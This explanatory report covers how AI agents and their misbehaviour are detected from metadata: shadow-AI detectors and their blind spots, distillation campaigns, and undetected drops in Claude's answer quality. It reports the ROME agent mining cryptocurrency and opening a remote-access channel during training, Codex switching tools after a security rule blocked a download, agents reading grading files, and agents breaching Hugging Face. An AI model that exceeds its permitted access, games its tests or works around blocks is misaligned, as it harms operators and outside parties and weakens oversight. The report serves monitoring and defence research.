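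Shadow AI is AI that employees use without their IT department's approval. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, and 61% avoided revealing when they had used it. Their study is mainly about well-meaning employees who install an agent, or write one in a few dozen lines of code, often without knowing that a policy exists. These employees don't try to hide the agent, but a home-made one has no product name or installer, so a list of installed software will not include it.

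### Behaviour and identity

Canale and Soulis divide everything a workstation can record about a program into identity and behaviour. Identity is any text that names software or a service, such as a product name, a publisher's signature, a package name, or the host name or address range of a remote server. Behaviour is everything else: which programs started which others (the process tree), what happens to files, and the number, duration, timing and volume of network connections. The names of general-purpose components count as behaviour, because an observer can tell from "python.exe" what kind of process is running but not whose product it is.

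Identity and behaviour data are both metadata. A remote server's address is part of a program's identity, even when encryption hides what the program sends there. Connection counts, message sizes and response times are part of its behaviour, so any limit on what behaviour can reveal applies to them too.

An agent's behaviour can look distinctive. For *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, Hernández and Lo Prete (2026) recorded the system calls (requests that programs make to the operating system) of three commercial coding agents. Each agent kept a connection to its model open. Whenever the model chose a command, the agent started a shell (a program that runs text commands), ran that one command in it and sent the result back to the model. In one session, the agent repeated this loop five times in 10 seconds, and the operating system logged 64 program starts while the developer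 saw a single reply.

Canale and Soulis turned this pattern into two rules. The interpreter rule flags a program that runs scripts, such as Python or Node.js, if it has an encrypted web connection open and a shell among its children or grandchildren in the process tree. The any-process rule applies the same two conditions to every program. Neither rule needs a list of AI products, so in principle either could detect an agent that nobody has catalogued.

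### Behavioural twins

Write β(p) for the behaviour of a running program p, and ι(p) for its identities, including those of the services it contacts. An observer on the workstation can record the pair

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p)).

Two programs a and b are behavioural twins if β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b). Now take any detector f whose verdict depends only on β. Since the twins have the same β,

f(a) = f(b).

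Suppose a is an agent and b is not. If the detector flags both, b is a false alarm, and if it flags neither, it misses a.

Canale and Soulis concede that this is mathematically trivial. It matters only if twins exist as real programs, so they built some. One of their test agents is a Python script that keeps a connection to Anthropic's API open, sends a request every five seconds and passes a harmless command to a shell. Its twin is the same script with the address changed to that of PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The two scripts have the same process tree, shell and pattern of connections. The first is a stand-in for an agent and the second an ordinary automation script only because they connect to different services.

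A detector that gives scores instead of verdicts also can't distinguish an agent from a script with the same behaviour, because both receive the same score and no threshold can separate them. Suppose a company's computers run 20 such scripts for every agent. An alarm on that behaviour will be right about 5% of the time (1 in 21), and even a more sophisticated detector can't improve on that without another kind of information.

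Few programs have exactly the same processes and connections as an AI agent, but many have similar ones. The command "npm install", which JavaScript developers use to add packages, downloads files over an encrypted connection and may run their installation scripts in a shell. Test runners and build systems also start shells. Agents differ from these programs in timing and volume, so a rule that ignores both will tend to flag these programs as agents.

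Coding agents can also set off security rules written to catch attackers. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) describes seven days of such cases among the security company's customers in June 2026. Measured by machines affected, 56.2% of the blocked actions involved access to stored credentials and 28.8% involved running programs. In one case, a rule blocked the Windows utility that OpenAI's Codex was using to download the Python installer from its official site. Codex tried several variations and then switched to another utility, as a human attacker might. The data show that agents' behaviour can resemble an attacker's on working machines as well as in constructed tests, but Sophos calls the data a first pass, and they do not include the share of agents that set off alarms.

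### Six layers of traces

How much identity an observer can add to behaviour depends on the agent. Canale and Soulis sort the traces on a workstation into six layers, and compared what a commercial agent and their own Python script left in each:

| Layer | What it includes | Claude Code | Home-made Python agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software identity | Program name, install path, publisher's signature | Recognisable by its install path | Only "python.exe" |
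| Running processes | Command line, parent and child processes | Two kinds of shell | One shell |
| Network | Open connections and the services they reach | Connection to Anthropic's API | Connection to Anthropic's API |
| Installation | Records of installed programs, packages and editor extensions | Editor extension, package and launcher script | None |
| Configuration | Settings, data folders and tool definitions | Configuration and data folders | None |
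| History | Records of past use | Time of last activity in its project folder | None |

The process and network layers show what is happening now, while the others mostly show what someone has installed or used. Claude Code left evidence in all six layers and could still be detected when idle. The script left useful evidence in two layers, and that evidence disappears when the script stops. Windows then has, at most, a record that Python ran.

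This difference limits any inventory based on products. A preview feature in Microsoft's Defender security software finds supported agents on Windows computers, including Claude Code, Cursor and ChatGPT Desktop. Each inventory entry represents one type of agent used by one person on one computer, so running Claude Code in 15 project folders on a laptop creates only one entry. This is a sensible way to count known products, but a home-made script has no agent type to match.

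Recognising known products takes work too. The three agents that Hernández and Lo Prete studied had the same loop but ran in different ways. Claude Code was a program bundled with the Bun runtime, Gemini CLI was a script that ran in the machine's shared Node.js interpreter, and Codex CLI was a standalone program. The researchers had to map each product's install paths and its place in the process tree before they could write rules about agents.

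Even a correct identification is weak evidence of use. When Canale and Soulis scanned their own workstation with administrator rights, they found two active background services, belonging to Claude Desktop and the Codex application, that run whether or not anybody opens those applications. An earlier version of their catalogue also reported leftovers of GitHub Copilot's command-line agent, because another Copilot product had started using the same folder.

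### How Agent Detector combines the evidence

Agent Detector, an open-source program by Canale and Soulis, scans a workstation every hour. It reads the lists of processes and connections that Windows already keeps, along with installation records, settings and execution history. It sends nothing over the network and does not read prompts or conversations. Its catalogue contains 39 AI tools and 184 entries for the host names and address ranges of AI services. When it finds an unapproved tool, it asks the user to acknowledge a notice but blocks nothing.

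Its main rule flags a program as a probable agent if the program communicates with a model and has a shell or interpreter among its child or grandchild processes. The process requirement is close to that of the two simple rules, but the main rule also requires a connection to a known model service instead of any encrypted connection. Other rules check for models running on the workstation itself, settings that redirect requests to an unfamiliar address, and servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving agents tools.

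Identifying the remote service is the difficult step, because Windows lists the address at the other end of a connection but not its name. Anthropic publishes a range of addresses reserved for its API, so the detector can recognise a connection to that range at any time. Many other providers use content-delivery networks, whose shared servers also carry unrelated websites, so an address alone is weak evidence that a computer is connecting to one of those providers.

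For these providers, the detector checks the Windows Domain Name System (DNS) cache, which briefly stores the addresses recently looked up for domain names. If the cache links a model provider's name to the address a program is connected to, the detector attributes the connection to that provider. It gives this finding low confidence because a program using an unrelated site at the same address would look the same. The finding reaches medium confidence, the level that counted as a detection in the tests, only if the program also runs a shell.

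### Results on one workstation

The test used 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 benign programs on a single Windows 11 laptop. Canale and Soulis ran the whole set five times with an ordinary user's rights and five times with an administrator's. In each trial they started a program, waited 8 seconds and then observed it for 24 seconds. They checked the simple rules about once a second, and Agent Detector scanned three times.

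The agents were scripts in three programming languages. Most contacted real AI services with an invalid key, so the services refused the requests and no model answered. One used a simulated model server on the laptop, one controlled a web browser, and one connected only part of the time. The three components were AI software that does not act by itself: a process with a file named like a local model's software, an MCP server on its own, and a client that contacted a model but had no tools. The benign programs were three behavioural twins, five ordinary development tasks, and a loop of commands in a shell that had inherited a setting for an AI service's address.

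The table shows the majority outcome of the five runs made with an ordinary user's rights. The precision and recall figures exclude the components. The first row shows results for a detector that looked only for the program names of known AI products.

| Detector | Agents detected, of 12 | Twins flagged, of 3 | Other benign programs flagged, of 6 | Components flagged, of 3 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
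| Product names | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0% |
| Interpreter rule | 9 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 69% | 75% |
| Any-process rule | 10 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 71% | 83% |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 100% | 100% |

Both behavioural rules flagged every twin and also "npm install". Both missed the agent with a local model, which had no outside connection, and the agent that controlled a browser, which had no shell. The interpreter rule missed one more agent because it identifies interpreters by file name. Outside the trials, on the same workstation, the any-process rule flagged Claude Code, which is an agent, but also the VS Code editor and Windows Explorer, which are not.

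Any behavioural rule that flags the original must also flag its twin, so the alarms on the twins were inevitable. They don't show how often a company would meet such programs, and the precision figures depend heavily on how many twins the test contains. The interpreter rule's precision would have been 90% without the three twins (nine correct alarms and one false one) and 22.5% with 30 twins. The alarms on "npm install" and VS Code are better evidence of a practical problem, because nobody designed those programs to resemble agents.

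Agent Detector's perfect score calls for more caution, and Canale and Soulis say that these figures make the detector look better than it is. It found two of the 12 agents, the one that contacted OpenAI and the intermittent one, in only three of five runs. In the runs with administrator rights, it found 11 agents and missed the intermittent one every time.

The researchers had also used five of the 21 agent and benign trials to correct the program. An early version raised a false alarm on the loop with the inherited setting. The next version missed all four agents whose providers use a content-delivery network. The researchers first blamed a lack of administrator rights, but a run with those rights missed the same agents. They then found the real cause, an error in how the program looked up entries in the DNS cache. These five trials therefore show that the corrections work, but not how the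 detector would handle unfamiliar programs.

The criterion for a detection was also generous. Agent Detector found both a model connection and a shell or interpreter in only 10 of the 12 agents. It reported the intermittent agent for its connection alone, as it did the client without tools. If a detection required both signs, Agent Detector identified no more agents than the any-process rule did, and its advantage was that it raised no false alarms. That result comes from nine programs, which were not a random sample of office software. Even if they had been, zero false alarms in nine would be compatible with a true rate of about one in three.

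The researchers also checked the detector against the AI tools on their workstation, using a separate script to list what the detector should find. All nine results matched. The script reads the same kinds of records as the detector, so this comparison tests the detector's logic more than it independently measures accuracy.

Early on, Agent Detector attributed an MCP server from one of the trials to the AI coding agent that was running the tests. This was correct, since the coding agent had started the process, but it would have spoiled the results. Canale and Soulis then started every trial through a short-lived launcher program, which broke the link to the coding agent in the process tree.

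### Evidence that lasts for minutes

In the main trials, the first scan came a few seconds after each agent started, when its DNS entry was still fresh. To test later scans, the researchers ran an agent for each of the four providers behind content-delivery networks and scanned every 15 seconds for six minutes. They did this three times. All the agents stayed connected throughout, but the detector could not attribute any of their connections after 295 seconds.

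Connections to Mistral, OpenRouter and Groq remained attributable for between two and five minutes. OpenAI's DNS answers expire after at most 60 seconds, and its connection was attributable for 55 seconds in the first repetition, 10 in the second and not at all in the third. Of the 288 scans, 168 attributed the connection. Attribution stopped because Windows had discarded the record that linked the address to a name, while the agents themselves had not changed.

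If an agent opens one connection and keeps it for an hour, an hourly scan that runs at a random moment has at most about a 1 in 12 chance of falling within a five-minute window, assuming no other program looks up the same name. Agents that reconnect often are easier to attribute because each new connection can renew the entry. In a second experiment, where the agents closed their connections after each call, the detector attributed 25 of the 31 connections it had a chance to find.

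Scans can also miss an agent that is active only intermittently. One test agent called its model every 10 seconds, closed the connection 5 seconds after each call and used a new shell for each command. The researchers ran it for about seven minutes and scanned it 40 times at random intervals. A connection was open during 18 scans, and Agent Detector reported the agent in 15 of those, or 38% of all 40 (95% confidence interval 23% to 54%). It found the connection and a shell at the same instant in only four scans. This agent connected to Anthropic's reserved addresses. If it had connected through a content-delivery network, where a connection alone is too weak as evidence, only those four scans would have counted.

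Repeated scans can make up for a low chance of detection per scan. If each scan had an independent 38% chance of finding the agent, five would find it about 90% of the time, provided it was working during all five. In the main trials, the scans were not independent, because both they and the agent's calls ran on regular schedules. Detection depended on whether the third scan began before the agent closed its connection, about 26 seconds into the trial. This timing explains why one set of five runs had three detections and the other had none.

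A scan took a median of 154 milliseconds and used 406 milliseconds of processor time, spread over several cores. Scanning every five minutes instead of every hour would therefore use about two minutes of processor time a day, which most laptops could spare. Windows tools can also log each new process, connection and name lookup as it happens, so a rule could flag any program that looks up a model provider and then starts a shell. Such a rule would catch short-lived agents and would not depend on the cache. Canale and Soulis did not test one, and point out that it would require a company to collect and store much more data.

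Other gaps remain however often Agent Detector scans. In separate trials, it missed an agent that reached its model through an intermediary service not listed in the catalogue, and another that ran in a virtual machine on the same laptop. The behavioural rules did flag the first agent, but they would also have flagged an ordinary script that behaved the same way. Agents that run entirely in a provider's cloud leave no processes on the workstation.

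### Whether timing could replace names

The twin argument applies to programs that behave identically in every respect an observer records. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that real agents and real automation may differ in ways their simple rules ignore. A model's answer arrives as a stream of tokens, and Pouryousef and colleagues recognised models from such patterns in network traffic. An agent also tends to run its next command just after an answer ends. A detector that measured these behaviours might separate an agent from a script without knowing the name of any service.

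The experiment could not test this possibility. Because the services rejected the invalid keys, the synthetic agents never received a streamed answer or chose a command in response to one. This made them easier to imitate than real agents would be. Canale and Soulis leave a comparison of real agents with real automation to later work.

In *AgentCgroup* (2026), a study of coding agents on 144 tasks, the model's reasoning took 40–45% of the time, and tool calls and start-up took the rest. Alternation between long waits for a remote answer and bursts of local work could help distinguish agents from installation scripts, most of which probably do not run this way. But the agents' demand for computing resources varied 20-fold between tasks and 1.8-fold between runs of the same task, so a baseline for one job might not fit the next.

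Detailed data on behaviour have already helped identify AI agents on websites. In *FP-Agent*, Wang (2026) had people and seven AI browsing agents book flights, shop and use a forum on a specially built site. Differences in typing, scrolling and mouse movement distinguished the agents from the people and from one another. Technical details of the browser, which relate more to identity than to behaviour, were of limited use when several agents shared them. Wang's classifier detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection detected only one.

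Akamai, which protects websites from unwanted automated traffic, likewise found that agents often paused for two to three seconds between mouse events. When a person opened a page, clicked one link and left, Akamai's model sometimes mistook them for an agent. These comparisons are between agents and people, but a detector on a workstation has the harder task of separating agents from other software, which doesn't move a mouse like a person either.

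Once an observer knows which program is the agent, a record of its activity can also indicate which task it is doing. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) ran Codex in an isolated environment on 77 tasks, three times each with three different models, and logged the commands it ran, the files it opened and the hosts it contacted. In 92.2% of comparisons, a set of runs of the same task was more alike than a set that included runs of another task. The test made tasks easier to tell apart, because the other task was always the one whose instructions differed most. The logs also included file and host names, which Canale and Soulis count as part of identity, so the result does not show that timing and process structure alone would be enough to distinguish tasks.

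The logs still contained information that the agent's results did not. Bühler and colleagues found that, of the tasks in which all three runs passed their tests, the agent had done things unrelated to the task in 18% and had read the grading files in 7%.

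## Misbehaviour first noticed through connections and request counts

Bühler and colleagues could see what their agent did outside its task because they logged every command, file and host. Few operators read such logs for every run, and sometimes they look only because a connection has broken a rule. This happened to an Alibaba-affiliated team in China while it was training a coding agent called ROME, according to the team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025).

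### A firewall alert during training

The team was using reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts a task over many steps, a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt ran in its own sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent could execute code. The software managing the sandboxes could run tens of thousands at once and restrict each one's network access.

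Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security-policy violations from the training servers. Some alerts were for attempts to probe or reach machines on the internal network, and others were for traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform calculations to earn digital money.

The researchers write that their first signal came from the firewall, not from their training curves. Such curves usually plot quantities like the average score. Since the score depended on whether the agent's work passed its tests, mining on the side might not have changed the curves at all. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* states that the behaviour was absent from the training stage, but this is a misreading, because the agent misbehaved during training.

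### From the alerts to the agent

At first the team treated the alerts as an ordinary security incident, caused by a faulty setting for outgoing traffic or by an outside break-in. This was sensible, because either would produce forbidden connections from those servers, and both are presumably much more common than an agent that starts mining without being asked.

The violations then returned at irregular intervals over several training runs. A faulty setting would probably have produced a steadier pattern, so the irregularity made that explanation less likely, but an intruder could still have been responsible. Up to this point the team had only connection data, which showed that something on the training servers was breaking the network rules and was probably mining. The data did not show which program was responsible or whether a person was controlling it.

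The researchers compared the times of the firewall alerts with their own system records and training logs. The forbidden traffic, whose timing had looked random, consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was calling tools and executing code.

The strength of such a match depends on how often agents run code anyway. If code is running on a server for a share p of the time, the probability that k independent alerts all fall within those periods by chance is

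pᵏ.

If a single agent runs code 10% of the time, the chance that five unrelated alerts would all coincide with its code runs is 1 in 100,000. But if 50 agents share the server and each independently runs code 10% of the time, at least one is running code 99.5% of the time, and all five alerts would match by chance in about 97% of cases. The match is therefore informative only if the investigator can trace each alert to a particular sandbox or episode. The team reports that specific episodes matched but doesn't say how many alerts there were, so the odds can't be calculated.

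The contents of the logs were stronger evidence because they recorded the agent starting the tool calls and the code that led to the network traffic. The task prompts had not asked for this, and the tasks did not require it. Reading the logs and prompts requires at least grey-box access. With only the firewall alerts, a cloud company could have warned its customer that the servers seemed to be mining, but could not have said that an AI agent was responsible.

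In the most serious instance, the agent opened a remote-access channel from a cloud server to an outside address. Firewalls mainly block uninvited incoming connections, so a channel opened from within can bypass much of that protection. The agent also diverted graphics processors from training to cryptocurrency mining, which raised the team's costs.

The reason for the agent's behaviour is less certain. The researchers regard it as a spontaneous side effect of reinforcement learning. Live Science calls the trigger for the mining unclear and suggests that the training data may have included material about mining. Another possible source is the files supplied with a task. Many of the team's tasks came from public code repositories, which can contain malicious programs that an agent runs without any sign of what they do. The researchers later planted such files in test tasks to imitate real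 incidents, but they do not say whether they had ruled out this cause for the original incident. Their account also rests entirely on their own records. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded to requests for comment.

### Thousands of accounts working together

A company that sells access to a model can't inspect its customers' programs, but it can count their accounts and requests and, unlike an observer on the network path, read their prompts. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described how it had used this information to detect large-scale distillation, which is the training of one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models, but Anthropic objects to covert campaigns that copy Claude without permission.

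In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The accounts it traced to DeepSeek sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods, which suggested that one operator was dividing the work among them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Many ordinary customers try a new model on its first day, so a quick switch is stronger evidence of coordination when many supposedly unrelated accounts make it together than when a single account does.

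Anthropic gave more detailed figures in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Dividing the requests by the accounts and days gives very different averages for three of the campaigns:

| Company | Requests | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | 1 day | About 860 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
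| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |

At Alibaba's peak, the average account sent a request every 100 seconds, day and night. No person works like that, although a legitimate automated service might. Moonshot's accounts averaged about as many requests as an occasional user sends. They belonged to a proxy service, which resells access to models, and may also have carried other people's requests, so their actual rates could have been higher. Even so, a per-account request limit low enough to catch them would probably have caught many ordinary users.

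Together, those 5,380 accounts sent almost 30,000 requests a day for Moonshot, but Anthropic could calculate that total only after working out that the accounts were connected. Anthropic says it uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to find accounts run by proxy services, then tries to attribute them to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time. For the February cases, it compared network addresses, request metadata and technical infrastructure. It traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

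Metadata could link the accounts but not show their purpose. One proxy service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers. A busy reseller with no interest in distillation could produce the same request counts and timing.

Anthropic therefore also needed the content of the prompts. An example prompt in its February report asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and back its findings with complete, transparent reasoning. One such request looks harmless, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations of a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. In the Alibaba campaign, every request contained a fixed instruction to write out the reasoning before the answer, and Alibaba converted the results into training data. Anthropic already had classifiers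 to detect such attempts by February, and it strengthened them during 2026.

Sometimes the content looks ordinary as well. Anthropic found that Moonshot had silently forwarded requests from its customers to Claude and presented Claude's answers as its Kimi model's. Real people had written those requests for their own purposes, so few would have seemed odd individually. Moonshot's later attempts to extract Claude's reasoning from the saved exchanges were more distinctive.

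Anthropic published totals and sample prompts but not the request records behind its attributions, so outsiders cannot verify some of them. It also has an interest in the conclusion, since it sells the model that these companies allegedly copied, and it used the February findings to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips.

### Rules, signatures and shared traits

Misbehaviour was easier to detect with the firewall than with most of the detectors described so far. A training server needs few outside connections, so its operator can list the permitted ones and treat any other as a violation, without learning a baseline from traffic that changes from hour to hour. If normal work almost never breaks the rule, false alarms are rare, and an alert is worth investigating even when real misbehaviour is rare too.

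A rule based on a list of permitted connections is harder to write for an agent that browses the web or installs software from many sources, because the list becomes very long. The rule also fails if the agent misuses a permitted connection, for example by sending stolen data to a website it is allowed to download code from.

Mining can also be detected through its connections. Mining programs usually have to exchange work and results with other computers, and security companies can catalogue the addresses and message formats involved. A firewall can recognise this signature without any information about AI, but a signature covers only misbehaviour that somebody has already seen. If ROME had used the same processors for a new purpose that needed no outside connection, the firewall would have had no traffic to match.

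Anthropic could not rely on such a strict rule, because many customers normally use Claude heavily. It looked for traits shared by supposedly independent accounts, such as payment methods, timing and wording. An operator can vary all of these, though doing so takes some effort. An operator can also continue a campaign after its accounts are banned. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

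### How much went undetected

A published detection doesn't show what share of cases the detector catches, which is its recall. The true number of cases is about the number detected divided by recall, so ten known incidents could mean about 11 in total if recall is 90%, or 1,000 if it is 1%. Neither Anthropic nor the ROME team has published a recall figure.

Sometimes an outside party notices the effects of misbehaviour that an AI developer missed. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected an intrusion into its production systems. It reported in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the entire intrusion. The agents were OpenAI's. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting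 security flaws and escaping from their test environments.

Outsiders also cannot always tell why a total has changed. In June 2026, Anthropic told two US senators that Alibaba had obtained about 28 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. In September, Anthropic put the total for May to July at more than 151 million. Even if all 28 million exchanges took place after April, at least 123 million would remain for the 56 days from 6 June to 31 July, or about 2.2 million a day. That is below the reported daily peak of nearly 3 million, so the campaign may have grown after Anthropic wrote to the senators. Anthropic may instead have found earlier traffic that it had missed.

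The same uncertainty affects claims that a defence works. In October Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited early evidence that new safeguards had cut the amount of harvested data by about 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer tokens of Claude's reasoning. If the estimate counts only extraction that Anthropic recognises, distillers who moved to undetected accounts would make the safeguards look more effective than they are.

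Two independent ways of finding cases can be compared to estimate how many both missed. Suppose a firewall flags 20 bad episodes, a review of the logs finds 50, and 10 appear on both lists. The review found half of the firewall's cases, so its recall is roughly 50%, and the total is about 50 / 0.5 = 100. The two lists together contain 60 different episodes, which leaves about 40 that neither method found. The true number is probably higher, because conspicuous episodes tend to appear on both lists and make each method seem more thorough than it is.

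The ROME team had the data for such a comparison. After the incident, they gathered the logs from their entire dataset and sorted the unsafe behaviour into three groups: safety and security, controllability, and trustworthiness. They do not report how many of those episodes had also set off the firewall.

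## A service that ran normally while its answers got worse

Alibaba's firewall and Anthropic's request counts revealed misbehaviour because the misbehaviour changed something software could count. A model can also fail without changing any such count. In August and September 2025, and again in March and April 2026, Anthropic's Claude gave some users worse answers for weeks while the service kept running. Anthropic published a detailed explanation each time, so outsiders can compare what went wrong with what the company's monitoring measured.

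### What the usual health measures count

Engineers judge an online service by a few standard measures. One is availability, the share of time in which the service responds at all. A service with 99.9% availability is down for about nine hours a year. To check it, software sends a request once or twice a minute and looks for a code that means success. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a guide for engineers, recommends four other measures: errors, response time, traffic and saturation. If a model kept answering promptly but badly, most of them would barely change:

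| Measure | What it counts | Likely reading if answers are prompt but bad |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Share of time in which the service responds | Normal |
| Error rate | Share of requests that fail | Normal, if only error codes count as failures |
| Response time | Wait for an answer | Normal, or shorter if the model reasons less |
| Traffic | Requests per second | Higher if users repeat their questions, lower if they give up |
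| Saturation | How close the machines are to full capacity | Follows traffic and response time |

The number of open connections would not help either, since by Little's law it depends only on the request rate and the duration. Google's guide counts a success code with the wrong content as an error, but notes that only an end-to-end test, which checks the content itself, can detect it. Engineers know what an ordinary web page should contain, but a chatbot can give many good answers to the same question, so someone has to judge each one.

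On 4 September 2025, Anthropic fixed two faults that show the difference this makes. Claude Opus 4.1 began returning errors at 14:30 UTC. According to *Elevated errors on Claude 4.1 Opus* (2025), a notice on Anthropic's status page, the company was investigating by 14:51, and the error rate was back to normal at 15:15, 45 minutes after the errors began. The same day, Anthropic deployed a fix for a fault that had been lowering the quality of some answers for 30 days, since 5 August.

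Microsoft's records suggest that this pattern is common. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed incidents at the company from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Of the most serious AI incidents, 14.5% involved bad output from requests that had finished without an error. Chen and colleagues attribute the high share of human reports partly to monitors adapted from other kinds of service, and partly to the immaturity of the AI services, 45.9% of which were still in development or preview. Monitoring may have improved since February 2024.

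### Three overlapping faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline of August and September 2025 to three faults. The first was a routing error. From 5 August, some ordinary requests went by mistake to servers being prepared for a version of Claude Sonnet 4 with a context window (the amount of text a model can consider at once) of one million tokens, and received worse answers. At first the error affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which distributes requests among servers, misdirected many more. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16%.

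About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. This is much higher than the share of requests that were misrouted, because frequent users had many chances to hit the error. If each conversation had an independent 0.8% chance of reaching a wrong server, a user with 45 conversations would have a 30% chance of being affected. Follow-up messages also tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users received a series of poor answers while others saw nothing wrong. The misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

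The second fault corrupted the output. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the server picks one at random according to those probabilities. On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers then occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. An answer in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code might contain an obvious syntax error.

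This fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025), published on 30 August, quotes a status notice in which Anthropic said it had reversed a software update that made Opus 4.1 worse for 56.5 hours. The dates match, so Anthropic seems to have fixed Opus 4.1 several days before Sonnet 4.

The third fault involved a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. Claude is too large for one chip, so the server has to compare token probabilities across many of them. The model calculated these probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits. Different operations could then give different results for which token was the most probable, and the most probable one sometimes disappeared from the candidates. Anthropic had added a workaround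 for one form of this problem in December 2024.

In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the code to fix what it believed was the root cause, and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding an error in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). Batch size usually depends on traffic, so other people's requests may have affected whether an answer was wrong. The error also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

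Anthropic confirmed the compiler fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports that fitted the fault. It never reproduced the fault in Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too as a precaution. In its account, Anthropic does not mention a rise in error rates or response times for any of the three faults.

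### Why users noticed first

Before these incidents, Anthropic checked its updates with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks, and released them to small groups first. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the decline because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it could still pass a test, and because the scores varied too much from run to run.

A small share of bad answers is hard to detect from an average score. If misrouted requests scored 30 percentage points lower on a test and 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the average would fall by 0.24 points. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparing two versions question by question can distinguish a 0.3% drop from noise, but this drop would be smaller. A test that bypassed the faulty routing would have found no drop. Anthropic said afterwards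 that it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems its customers use.

Users were judging answers to their own work, but at first their complaints did not clearly show a problem either. If users complained about 1% of normal answers and 10% of misrouted ones, misrouting 0.8% of requests would raise the overall complaint rate from 1% to 1.07%, an increase that ordinary variation could easily hide. Misrouting 16% would raise it to 2.44%, more than twice the normal rate. This is consistent with Anthropic's account, in which the early August reports looked like normal variation and complaints rose sharply on 29 August. Even then, Anthropic did not immediately connect the complaints with that day's load-balancing change, because the change seemed routine. The three faults also caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause.

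Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. Although the engineers knew people were complaining, they often could not examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults. Participants in the workshops held by Rao and colleagues raised the same problem, asking how to review a system's logs while preserving privacy.

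By 9 September, Anthropic had found and fixed two of the faults. In its status report on the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), the company thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the faults.

### Claude Code in 2026

On 23 April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explained a second decline. This time the servers running the models worked properly. All three causes were in the software between the model and the user, so someone who tested the same models through the API would have found nothing wrong.

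| Change | In force | Duration | Effect on quality | Effect on outside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | 34 days | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | Faster answers, fewer tokens |
| Earlier reasoning repeatedly deleted | 26 March to 10 April | 15 days | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool | Usage limits probably reached sooner |
| Limits on the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | 4 days | Worse code | Shorter messages |

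Anthropic made the first change deliberately, because at the previous setting the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In the company's tests, the lower setting made answers slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change to users in Claude Code, and most of them kept the new setting. It restored the old one after users said they would rather wait for better answers. Throughout those 34 days, a monitor of response times would have recorded an improvement.

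The second change was meant to make resuming an old session cheaper. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back to it with each request. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the old reasoning once. Instead, it did so on every turn for the rest of the session, and Claude gradually lost the record of why it had chosen its approach.

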